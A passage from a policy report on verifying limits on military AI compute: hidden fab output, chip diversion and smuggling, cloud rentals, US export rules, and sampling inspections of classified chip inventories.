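The figure depends heavily on the fab's defect rate. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a wafer yields only about 12 good dies, so the army would need some 800 wafers, or 0.7 percent of the year's output. A designer can also salvage flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. The H100 uses 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die for this reason. If salvaging raised the yield to 50 usable dies per wafer, 200 wafers would be enough.

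As in the baseline count, inspectors can reliably detect a shortfall of about 3.3 standard errors. To detect 330 missing wafers in a year, they need a standard error of about 100 wafers, or 0.08 percent of output. Counting this precisely is relatively easy because wafers come in whole numbers, each has a number engraved on it, and a modern fab's software tracks every one, since a finished wafer is worth thousands of dollars. Checking that nobody has falsified the software's records is harder.

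### Under-reported output at a declared fab

A fab manager who wanted to hide 330 wafers could report them as scrap. If the fab normally ruined 2 percent of its wafers, it would scrap 2,400 a year, about seven times the number the army needs. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the ruined wafers and watch someone crush them.

The manager could also hide dies without hiding any wafers. Suppose the fab openly uses 5,000 wafers a year for uncapped chips and gets 150,000 good dies from them. If it reports 28 good dies per wafer when it really gets 30, it has 10,000 to spare. Yields vary by more than that from one batch to the next, so the report would look normal. The check is to account for every position on the wafer:

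positions on the wafers = good dies + rejected dies + dies used up in testing

For 5,000 wafers that comes to about 315,000 dies, over half of them rejects. A rejected die may still work well enough for military use, so failed dies need to stay in the building until someone destroys them in front of an inspector. Inspectors don't need to know why each die failed.

Baker suggests three checks on under-reporting. The first is to put instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supplies. The best place is probably the lithography machine, which every wafer passes through many times. The machine projects each layer's pattern through a patterned plate called a mask, and each chip design needs different masks. An instrument that read the mask's number and counted exposures would show how many wafers the fab had made of each design. The fab could defeat this by putting a false number on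 a duplicate set of masks, so inspectors would have to compare some masks with the declared designs. Chipmakers would object to a rival government's device on a machine that can cost more than $200 million, and the counts would reveal how much each customer had ordered.

Power readings are much less useful. A fab's air handling and idling machines draw power whether or not a given wafer is on the line, so the extra power used to make 0.3 percent more wafers would be too small to distinguish from daily variation.

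Baker's second check is to monitor what the fab buys. Records of blank wafer and chemical purchases would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent to reveal hidden production, and fabs use many blanks to test their machines. Memory purchases are far more revealing, because hiding 10,000 H100-class chips would take 50,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The three main memory makers' sales to Country A should be consistent with the number of chips its packaging plants declare.

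A state could get around the memory check by stockpiling memory stacks before the agreement, salvaging them from old chips or making its own. It could also design a chip without them. Such a chip would run large models poorly, but it could still exceed a cap on speed.

The third check is to watch every exit for unreported shipments. At 25 wafers to a carrier, a fab making 10,000 wafers a month sends out about 400 carriers a month, or 13 a day. A small team could open each one, count the wafers and look at the size of the dies, since an H100-class die is several times larger than a phone processor. Sawn dies are harder to control. One H100-sized die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 10,000 of them weigh 15 kilograms and would fit in a backpack. Employees, waste skips and repair vans leave a fab every day, and any of them could carry dies out.

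Exit monitoring works best if the fab may release only whole wafers, through one gate, to declared packaging plants. Inspectors at those plants would compare the number of dies arriving with the number of chips leaving. A secret packaging line would still be a risk, because packaging 10,000 chips a year takes much less equipment than making the dies.

Thousands of people work at a large fab, and some of them would know about unrecorded batches. Baker proposes supplementing all of these checks with broad authority to interview staff and collect tips. But an engineer in an authoritarian state would take a serious risk by answering honestly.

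### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, watching the exits around the clock for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a town about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

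At Votkinsk the inspectors checked vehicles leaving the plant that could carry an SS-20. They could measure the cargo, and several times a year they could have a missile canister opened and look inside. From 1990 they also used a large X-ray machine to image part of each missile in its canister. In March 1990 the Soviets sent missiles out before the two sides had agreed on how inspectors could use the machine, which caused a dispute. Inspections continued, and START I kept Americans at Votkinsk until December 2009. New START replaced the permanent team with advance notice of each missile leaving the plant.

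The inspectors had no right to enter the production buildings. They learned the number and type of missiles that left the plant, but not how it built them or how many unfinished ones were inside. This arrangement is attractive for a military fab, and it shows that a rival can accept permanent inspectors if they stay at the gate.

Watching one plant revealed nothing about any other. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile from a different design bureau. Russia had developed the missile after the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. According to Baker, the accusation came about five years after development began.

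The precedent is also weaker for chips because missiles are much larger. An SS-25 weighed about 45 tonnes and needed a special vehicle, so the Votkinsk inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold one. Even a small parcel can hold chips, so the gate team at a fab would have to search small packages and people.

### Undeclared machines at a declared fab

If instruments count every wafer on the declared machines, a cheating fab has a reason to use undeclared ones. Baker proposes inspecting for undeclared equipment, comparing the building with its design drawings to find secret rooms, monitoring purchases, and checking machines and components coming in through the gates and chips going out.

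A fab could process the 330 hidden wafers without buying another lithography machine. If each wafer passes through lithography 70 times and each machine handles 150 wafers an hour, the work would take about 155 hours a year, less than a week of one machine's time. The fab could fit that between scheduled jobs on a declared machine. Inspectors would therefore learn little from finding no secret machines unless the declared ones also had instruments.

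A military would need secret chipmaking machines if it wanted many more than 10,000 chips, or if the monitoring instruments worked. Lithography machines are the ones to look for because they are large, expensive and few. An EUV machine ships in about 40 freight containers. The older machines that Chinese fabs rely on are smaller but still need heavy transport and a special floor, so smuggling one past a gate team would be difficult.

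A register of chipmaking machines has the same baseline problem as a register of chips, because a fab could have installed extra machines years before inspectors arrived. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testified to a US Senate committee in June that China was still buying enormous volumes of chipmaking equipment, including from suppliers in Japan and the Netherlands. Manufacturers know where they installed each machine, and their engineers usually visit to maintain it, so service records may be the best way to find machines that a state left off its list, at least for imported models.

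Inspectors would also see commercially sensitive information. A list of a fab's equipment helps a competitor work out how the fab makes its chips, so chipmakers would want inspectors with no ties to the industry and a rule against taking notes on anything except lithography machines.

### An undeclared fab

To detect a secret fab, Baker suggests using satellites and other national intelligence to spot construction, monitoring the companies that sell equipment and materials to fabs, and carrying out challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites that the state has not declared.

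Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity required, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. They concede that a covert fab becomes more feasible as a violation requires less computing. But they argue that a fab would still be easier to find than the small data centers that inspectors would also have to look for, so the search for data centers would fail first.

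That argument is convincing for a factory that supplies a whole industry, but less so for a research-scale line making 330 wafers a year, or about 28 a month. Universities and institutes already run small cleanrooms, and a military could describe its own as one of these. The military would still need at least one machine for every step in the process. Its yield would probably be terrible with so few wafers, but a defense ministry could accept that because it doesn't have to make a profit.

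A secret program can also hide very large equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had assembled a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine, finished in early 2025, filled nearly an entire factory floor but had not yet produced working chips. If the report is accurate, people who knew about the project revealed the machine, and monitoring ASML's sales would not have.

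A suspected fab is harder to clear out before an inspection than a suspected store of chips. An army can truck away boxes of chips overnight, but it can't remove a cleanroom, its water treatment plant and its vibration-proof floor in the two days before a visit. A challenge inspection of a fab can therefore still find evidence even if inspectors arrive late.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the draft agreement's rule that fabs nobody can monitor must stop production. The rule would make it expensive for Country A to refuse monitoring instruments, because its fab would also have to stop making phone processors.

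### Estimates of China's output

China is currently the clearest example of a state that could supply its own military with AI chips. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes logic dies for Huawei without EUV machines. Neither company publishes how many AI chips it makes, so outsiders have to estimate the number.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production differ widely. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies across its AI chip line. Some of the confusion arises because some figures count chips and others count dies, and each 910C contains two dies.

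More recently, Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. Feith was arguing for tighter export controls, and the estimates support his claim that the controls work. Huawei, by contrast, has an incentive to appear less dependent on foreign chips in its announcements.

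The low and high figures are 98,000 B300s apart. If a B300 is about three times as fast as an H100, the difference is close to 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 30 times the quantity of concern. An estimate made from outside the factories can show that China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States, but not whether the army has an extra 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Memory may limit Huawei more than logic dies do. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had built up stocks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei announced the same month that its next chip, the Ascend 950PR, would use memory it had designed itself. As domestic supply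 grows, foreign memory sales will become a less reliable way to estimate Chinese chip output.

Inspectors would also have to cover more than one site. Feith refers to dozens of fabs that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. Even if only half of those reports are right, the gate teams alone would number in the hundreds.

### Fabs that make secret chips

A fab may have secrets unrelated to AI. Militaries need chips for radars, missiles and encryption, and some want them from the most advanced production lines. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program meant to expand the protected manufacture of leading-edge chips for the government. In August 2025, the government bought about 10 percent of Intel, partly with the program's money.

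Suppose Country A's fab runs a similar program and excludes classified wafers from inspection. If these make up 1 percent of its output, 1,200 wafers a year would go uninspected, enough for 36,000 H100-class chips. That is more than three times the quantity of concern, and inspectors could not tell an honest fab from a dishonest one.

A photograph of a die can reveal its design, so inspectors would need checks that reveal less than a direct view of the wafers. An inspector could count classified wafers in covered carriers and hold the fab to an annual limit. A limit of 100 wafers would allow about 3,000 H100-class chips, though many programs would need more wafers. For wafers above the limit, the inspector could look through a screen that blurs everything except the lines between dies, which would show the size of the dies but not their contents. AI dies are usually close to the largest a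 lithography machine can print, about 858 square millimeters, while most radar and encryption chips are much smaller.

A designer can evade the size check by splitting an AI chip into many small dies and joining them later. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the classified dies to the packaging plant and confirm that nobody joined them into large packages or added high-bandwidth memory. X-rays could show the outline of a package without showing the circuits. A radar processor that needed high-bandwidth memory would require a negotiated exception.

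The United States would find these terms hard to accept at Intel. Secure Enclave is meant to keep foreigners away from the government's chips, and the agreement would bring inspectors onto the same premises. A separate building for classified work, with its own gate and a declared capacity too small to matter, would reduce this conflict, but it would cost billions of dollars and lose the benefit of sharing a commercial line.

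### Front customers and the November 2026 rule

A fab can unknowingly supply a military. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC notified the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

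The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Even if each was only a third as fast as an H100, together they would equal more than 600,000 H100s. TSMC could have counted every wafer correctly without knowing where the dies would go. The evidence came from someone who bought the finished product and opened it. An inspectorate could do the same with chips that turn up on the market.

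*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), shifted more of the burden of proof to manufacturers. It told fabs and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise in one of three ways. First, the chip's designer could be approved or authorized by the government. An authorized designer had to give the fab a form about its end users, which the fab passed to BIS, according to the law firm WSGR. Second, a fab that packaged the chip outside China and similar destinations could attest that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors or no high-bandwidth memory. Third, an approved packaging company could make a similar attestation.

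Feith warned in June 2026 that Chinese firms might still be able to order advanced chips from fabs such as TSMC and Samsung. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 mostly concerns remote access to data centers, but it also tightens the terms for manufacturers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it removes the second and third ways for designers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, other listed countries, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Those designers generally have to be approved or authorized.

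The rule also requires a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any country if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in some friendly countries, including Israel, can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. In April, BIS (2026) had extended the deadline for approval applications to December 31.

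The change closes a fast track for packaging companies. In the South Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) writes that the change aims to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that it could hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packagers.

The early effects suggest how disruptive such a presumption can be. It covers chips made on processes as old as 16 and 14 nanometers, which are common in phones and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

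These provisions apply only to exports, so they would not cover chips that a fab delivers to its own country's military. Intel, for example, needs no export licence to send a chip to the Pentagon. An agreement could apply the same presumption to domestic deliveries by treating every large chip from an advanced production line as uncapped until a test at the packaging plant shows that it is within the limits. The 30-billion-transistor threshold would be a reasonable starting point, since an H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the count covers all the dies in a package.

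## Detecting diversion from civilian stocks and rented computing

Even if inspectors accounted for every wafer in Country A's fab, the army could turn to a much larger supply of uncapped chips, the 2,000,000 that civilian companies legally own. Most of these are already running. If each is about as fast as an H100, the army needs only 10,000 of them, or 0.5 percent, to reach the quantity of concern.

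The army could gain access to civilian chips by removing them, renting them in place, hiring a contractor that owns some, or seizing a data center in an emergency. Only removal leaves a gap in the registry, and the other routes are not always violations. If the exemption applies to a list of sites, the army may use uncapped chips anywhere else as long as workload monitoring covers them. Inspectors therefore look for military work on uncapped chips that nobody monitors.

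### Chips that leave the building

An owner who gives chips to the army would probably report them as ordinary losses. Aarne and Petrie think this excuse would be much less convincing if fewer chips went missing innocently. If owners had to hand in every failed chip for destruction, the only innocent losses left would be thefts and clerical errors. If these came to 0.05 percent of 2 million chips a year, or 1,000 chips, another 10,000 missing chips would stand out.

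The army could spread the loss by taking 100 chips from each of 100 companies. No single company's figures would look strange, so the inspectorate would have to compare loss rates across owners and chip models.

Diversion can also show up in a company's finances. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025, 10,000 H100s bring in about $175 million a year. A company that gave them up would either want compensation or report lower revenue from the same declared capacity. This signal is much less useful for a state-owned company than for a listed one with outside auditors.

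Monitoring electricity use helps detect diversion only if the chips come from one place. Because 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, a 100-megawatt data center that lost them would use a tenth less power. If the same chips came from 100 sites, each site's use would fall by only 0.1 megawatts, and nobody would notice.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips they find are the registered ones. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-resistant cameras in data centers, and future chips that log when they are switched off, so that owners would have to explain those periods.

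### What chip smuggling shows about scale

The closest evidence of large-scale diversion is the smuggling of chips into China in violation of American export controls. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The chips enter Malaysia or another third country legally, and a shell company or distributor there relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center, and a single shipment of 10,000 could equal the whole quantity of concern.

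Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing and 3 percent of the world's. If 3 percent of Country A's civilian chips were diverted to its army, the army would gain 60,000.

Epoch AI estimated the flow from both ends. At the export end, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and allowed for smuggling that nobody had detected:

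smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived. If investigators detect a quarter of the trade, the total is 520,000, close to Epoch AI's median of about 530,000 for this end. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.3 million, and if they detect 80 percent, it is about 160,000. Epoch AI thinks the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Its central guess of 25 percent draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a weak basis for such an important number.

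At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median was about 700,000. Dealers can be found because they advertise. CNAS (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the study describes the data as patchy and likely unreliable.

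The alleged cases vary enormously in size:

| Case | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | US indictment, one executive arrested |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 unaccounted for | Under investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | US charges |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the computing in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could not have stored or used them all, and that brokers moved most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth into China.

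Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles the problem in Country A more closely because it ran real data centers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026) reports that an American official visiting a Malaysian data center in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging. None of this proves diversion, and Epoch AI's model does not rule out that none of the missing chips went to China. Singapore's investigation of the company and six people was still open in mid-November, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026).

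Sellers' records may have been inaccurate. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the tally Nvidia gave the US government understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. If so, inspectors relying on it would have missed five times the quantity of concern at one customer.

The United States has few people to check on buyers. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a congressional hearing that only 11 export control officers were doing checks overseas. The export control agency had about $191 million in funding, and its head of enforcement, David Peters, confirmed that smuggling was happening and said more money would pay for more agents and analysts. Better staffing might have caught some smuggling earlier, so the record may make diversion look easier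 than it would be with well-funded enforcement.

More importantly, the smuggling record makes diversion look harder than it would be for an army. A smuggler has to get chips across a border and may have to deceive customs officers. Country A's army would not have to move them across a border, and the police who might investigate it answer to the same government. Neither half of Epoch AI's method would work, since Country A would not indict its own army and the army would have no reason to advertise. Outsiders would depend on foreign suppliers, defectors and their own inspectors for evidence.

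### Renting chips where they stand

If the army rents chips in a civilian data center, the evidence is in the customer records, which cloud companies already keep in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that these companies meter use for billing and could in principle cut off a customer in real time. Inspectors could ask for each large customer's name and owner, and the number of chips it used.

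The army could hide behind a front company or spread its work across many small accounts. Experts convened by the institute estimated that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. In Country A, inspectors would then have to examine every customer with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. At most 2,000 customers could be that large at any one time, so this is feasible. If the army used 100 accounts, the threshold would have to fall to 100 H100-equivalents, and inspectors might have to examine up to 20,000 customers.

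The institute warns that companies would have to match access times, payment details and patterns of use across accounts to find coordinated small rentals, and that this would mainly affect lawful customers. Many of those customers would be universities and start-ups. But some of the institute's experts think routine users need so little computing that a well-chosen threshold would not affect most of them.

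Short rentals are easy to miss. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. Averaged over a month, that rental would equal about 380 chips running continuously. Customer reports should therefore include the largest number of chips used at once and the total number of operations.

Classified work is easier to spot because the army would want its own racks, a private network line and technicians with security clearances, and would probably reserve the machines for months. An inspector who found a locked hall in a commercial building, or job advertisements for cleared staff there, would have good reason to ask who the tenant was.

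### How the Pentagon rents computing

The US Defense Department buys cloud computing openly. Under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, signed in December 2022, its agencies can order up to $9 billion in services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

The department sorts its data by sensitivity. Public information can be stored on ordinary commercial servers, while the most sensitive unclassified data must stay on machines physically separate from those of non-government customers. Secret data goes to dedicated regions (groups of data centers that the cloud company runs as a unit) connected to the military's secret network. Only American citizens with security clearances may operate these regions. Amazon and Microsoft also run top-secret regions.

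Inspectors could see the Defense Department's name on an account in an ordinary cloud region and monitor its work like anyone else's, but they could do neither in a classified region. The agreement would have to list classified regions as defense sites and allow only capped chips there, even though private companies own the hardware.

That would be a large concession for the United States. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and high-performance computing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and restricted unclassified regions. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is enough power for about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 130 times the quantity of concern. Much of this capacity will serve civilian agencies and other unclassified users, but the United States would have to cap or open up a good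 part of a system it is still building. A rival would have little reason to sign otherwise.

### The American rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department has begun to regulate the remote use of chips. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries, including several in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this.

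Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at about 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

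The rule also applies when a data center starts renting its existing chips to a restricted company. The owner then needs authorization even though no chip has moved, according to National Law Review. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The drafters also anticipated some obvious evasions. Holland & Knight notes that the threshold counts linked data centers together if they work as a single pool. The rule also covers indirect customers, such as a company outside China that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

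The law's most useful feature for an agreement is its presumption about data centers that will not identify their customers. The seller must find out how the data center checks who its customers are and who owns them. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An agreement could apply the same presumption to uncapped chips. If an operator in Country A would not say who was using 1,000 of them, inspectors would count them as unmonitored military chips, so a contractor could no longer avoid the rules by citing secrecy.

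Sellers can send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new licence for those countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the buyer, product and quantity are reported monthly. These reports are more frequent than the draft agreement's 90-day updates, which suggests companies could give an inspectorate more current records.

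The rule is an imperfect model. Fourteen separate data centers, each just below the threshold, could together provide more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. Operators must file a report to use that exemption, but the report doesn't prove what the chips are doing. The Commerce Department says that a related 2023 rule has always applied when restricted companies use more than half of a data center's computing, which surprised many in the industry. An agreement between rivals would have to define remote use from the start, because rivals could not tolerate that kind of reinterpretation.

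Nobody yet knows how well the rule works. It limits foreign customers, which suits the government that enforces it, but the same limits in Country A would constrain Country A's own army. Cloud companies there should therefore send their customer reports directly to the inspectorate, not through a ministry that could edit them.

### Contractors' own machines

A defense contractor may own uncapped chips and use them for both weapons and commercial products. The registry would correctly list the chips under the company's name but wouldn't show the military use, so inspectors would have to learn from contracts, budgets and hiring which companies do military work.

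Public records can help detect diversion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted Nvidia chips and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts with uncredentialed suppliers. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

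The search identified buyers who deserved a closer look, but a purchase record can't show whether a university uses its chips for missile design or weather forecasting. A government that knew rivals were reading its procurement notices could also stop publishing them. Inspectors would do better if every large chip owner had to declare its military contracts and faced penalties for leaving any out.

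A contractor can also sell the army a model's answers instead of computing time. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security. If an officer queries a model running on a company's uncapped chips, the army uses those chips without buying or renting them. An inspector could find the arrangement in the contract and its scale in the company's usage logs, but would miss both by looking only for rented chips.

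### Taking over data centers in a crisis

Governments can also claim civilian computing by law. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of other work, and China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources. If Country A's army took over a data center, the chips would stay where they were, but inspectors would notice almost immediately because customers would all lose service at once and the army would probably shut out the inspectors and their monitoring equipment.

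The harder problem is that the warning would give governments little time. On the earlier assumptions, a data center with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in less than three hours, long before any government could respond. Reaching 10^27 would take almost four months, which leaves time for diplomacy or sanctions. Detecting a seizure would therefore do almost nothing to protect an agreement with the lower limit.

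Inspectors should therefore look for preparations for diversion. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, for example, American airlines commit particular aircraft to the Pentagon in advance, in return for government business. The Pentagon has called on them several times, most recently for the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. A similar deal with cloud companies would involve contracts, staff with security clearances and perhaps a line from a commercial data center to a military network. The agreement could require each state to declare such deals and to let monitoring continue in any data center the army took over.

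### Whether civilian workloads have to be checked

All these checks cost money and intrude on companies that have nothing to do with the army, but Aarne and Petrie argue that they are worth it. Even if a state had proved its claims about its known military sites and systems, a rival could still worry that nominally civilian computers were doing the same work. If almost every civilian user could prove something simple, such as that it was not running AI at all or only at a small scale, the army would have few places left to hide its work, which would support the state's claims about its military computing.

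They also say a government might not bother to check civilian computing if it is satisfied that its intelligence services can identify all the relevant military facilities, because the checks would then add little. But they concede that some dangerous military uses may not depend on any facility that is easy to detect.

Satellite images can't reveal military use of rented computing, because a data center looks the same from above whether its tenant is a bank or a missile command. The case for skipping civilian checks is stronger if a state cares only about computing that its rival's army could rely on in wartime. An army might not trust rented machines that a company could switch off, but this would worry it less if it could requisition the data center.

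Without workload monitoring, inspectors could confirm that the 2,000,000 civilian chips were in place and identify who was paying for large blocks of computing. They could still miss a front company with plausible owners, or a contractor that trained a targeting model between commercial jobs. The hardest case to detect would be a cloud company that did the army's work under its own name and recorded it as internal research, because there would be no customer to investigate. The cap would then restrict a pool of 12,500 H100-equivalents while the army had access to the 2,000,000 civilian chips.

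Monitoring would reveal the size of a training run but often not its purpose. Aarne and Petrie point out that it would be hard for a chip steering a drone to detect whether the drone carried packages or bombs. A ban on military work in civilian data centers would therefore be very hard to enforce. Inspectors could more easily check compliance with a rule that set the same training limits for every uncapped chip, whoever the customer was. The army would then gain little by posing as a bank, because the bank would face the same limits.

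## Checking a classified inventory by sampling

Country A keeps its 50,000 capped chips at five sites, D1 to D5, where the army will let inspectors see far less than a cloud company would in its data centers. The inspectors therefore have to learn as much as they can from a small number of chips. If a fifth of the pool were uncapped, testing 14 chips would probably expose it, provided the army could not influence which chips the inspectors chose or what reached the test bench.

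### The order of a visit

The army first has to freeze its list. When the inspectorate announces a visit to D3, the registry should stop accepting changes for that site, so that nobody can mark a chip as "in transit" after inspectors ask for it. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes a similar practice at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which handles plutonium for American nuclear weapons. The laboratory locks its accounting software before an inventory, and a sampling program then prints a list of items for staff to measure. Country A could avoid showing its whole list by handing over a code that commits it to the contents, as described earlier, and revealing only the lines that inspectors pick.

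Neither side should choose the chips alone. The army would avoid its uncapped chips, and a rival could use the choice to inspect a machine its spies had identified. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method for auditing private datasets that would also work here. The holder registers a coded list with several independent servers. A random number from a public network, which issues a new one every few seconds, then determines the sample. The holder can't know the number in advance, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. A rival needs only one of the servers to be honest, and it could run that server itself.

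A cheat could still register several versions of the list and present the one whose sample showed nothing wrong. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching Country A on one draw, letting it secretly choose from five draws would cut that chance to about 77 percent. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by accepting only one list under each agreed name, which for chips could mean one list per visit. Their method is weaker for physical objects than for datasets, because a commitment fixes a dataset's contents but doesn't stop the army from moving the chips on a list.

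The army therefore has to produce the sampled chips within a time limit. If inspectors asked for 60 chips, each in a different server, and a technician needed ten minutes to pull out a server, five technicians could finish in two hours. The limit should be shorter than the drive from the nearest other site, so that the army can't fetch a good chip from there. Short notice of inspections helps for the same reason. Baker notes that states with the IAEA's stronger inspection agreements accept visits at two hours' notice or less, compared with 24 hours under the older rules.

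Inspectors compare the chip's printed number, key and fingerprint with the registry on the bench. If a laboratory measured the chip before it entered the site, a match also establishes its type. A fingerprint takes about three seconds and a speed test perhaps half an hour, so inspectors could fingerprint every sampled chip and run the speed test on only a few.

Inspectors then look for chips that are not on the list.

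### Missing chips and unlisted chips

Baker distinguishes two kinds of inspection. In a "diversion detection" inspection, the inspectors name identifiers from the list and the operator has to show them the corresponding chips. In an "undeclared item" inspection, they check whether everything in the building is on the list. Financial auditors make the same distinction when they trace stock from the books to the warehouse floor and from the floor back to the books.

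Suppose Country A's army keeps its 50,000 capped chips and adds 10,000 uncapped ones that appear on no list. Inspectors who pick chips from the list will never find an uncapped one, however many they check. If they instead pick chips from the racks and look them up, about one in six will be unlisted, and 17 picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Picking from the list is the better test for the civilian stock, where the worry is that uncapped chips have left.

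Baker's undeclared item inspection also covers rooms that supposedly contain no chips. Inspectors look inside, use equipment that can detect chips, or leave a camera running. They compare the building with its drawings, as they would at a fab. They also watch the exits while they work so that nobody can move servers from an unchecked room into one they have already cleared.

Inspectors should count every chip and test only some. In most of its material areas, Los Alamos checks that every item is present and uses sampling only to choose which ones to measure. If D3 held 10,000 chips in servers of eight, inspectors would have 1,250 servers to count, which would take a little over five hours at 15 seconds each.

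### How many chips to test

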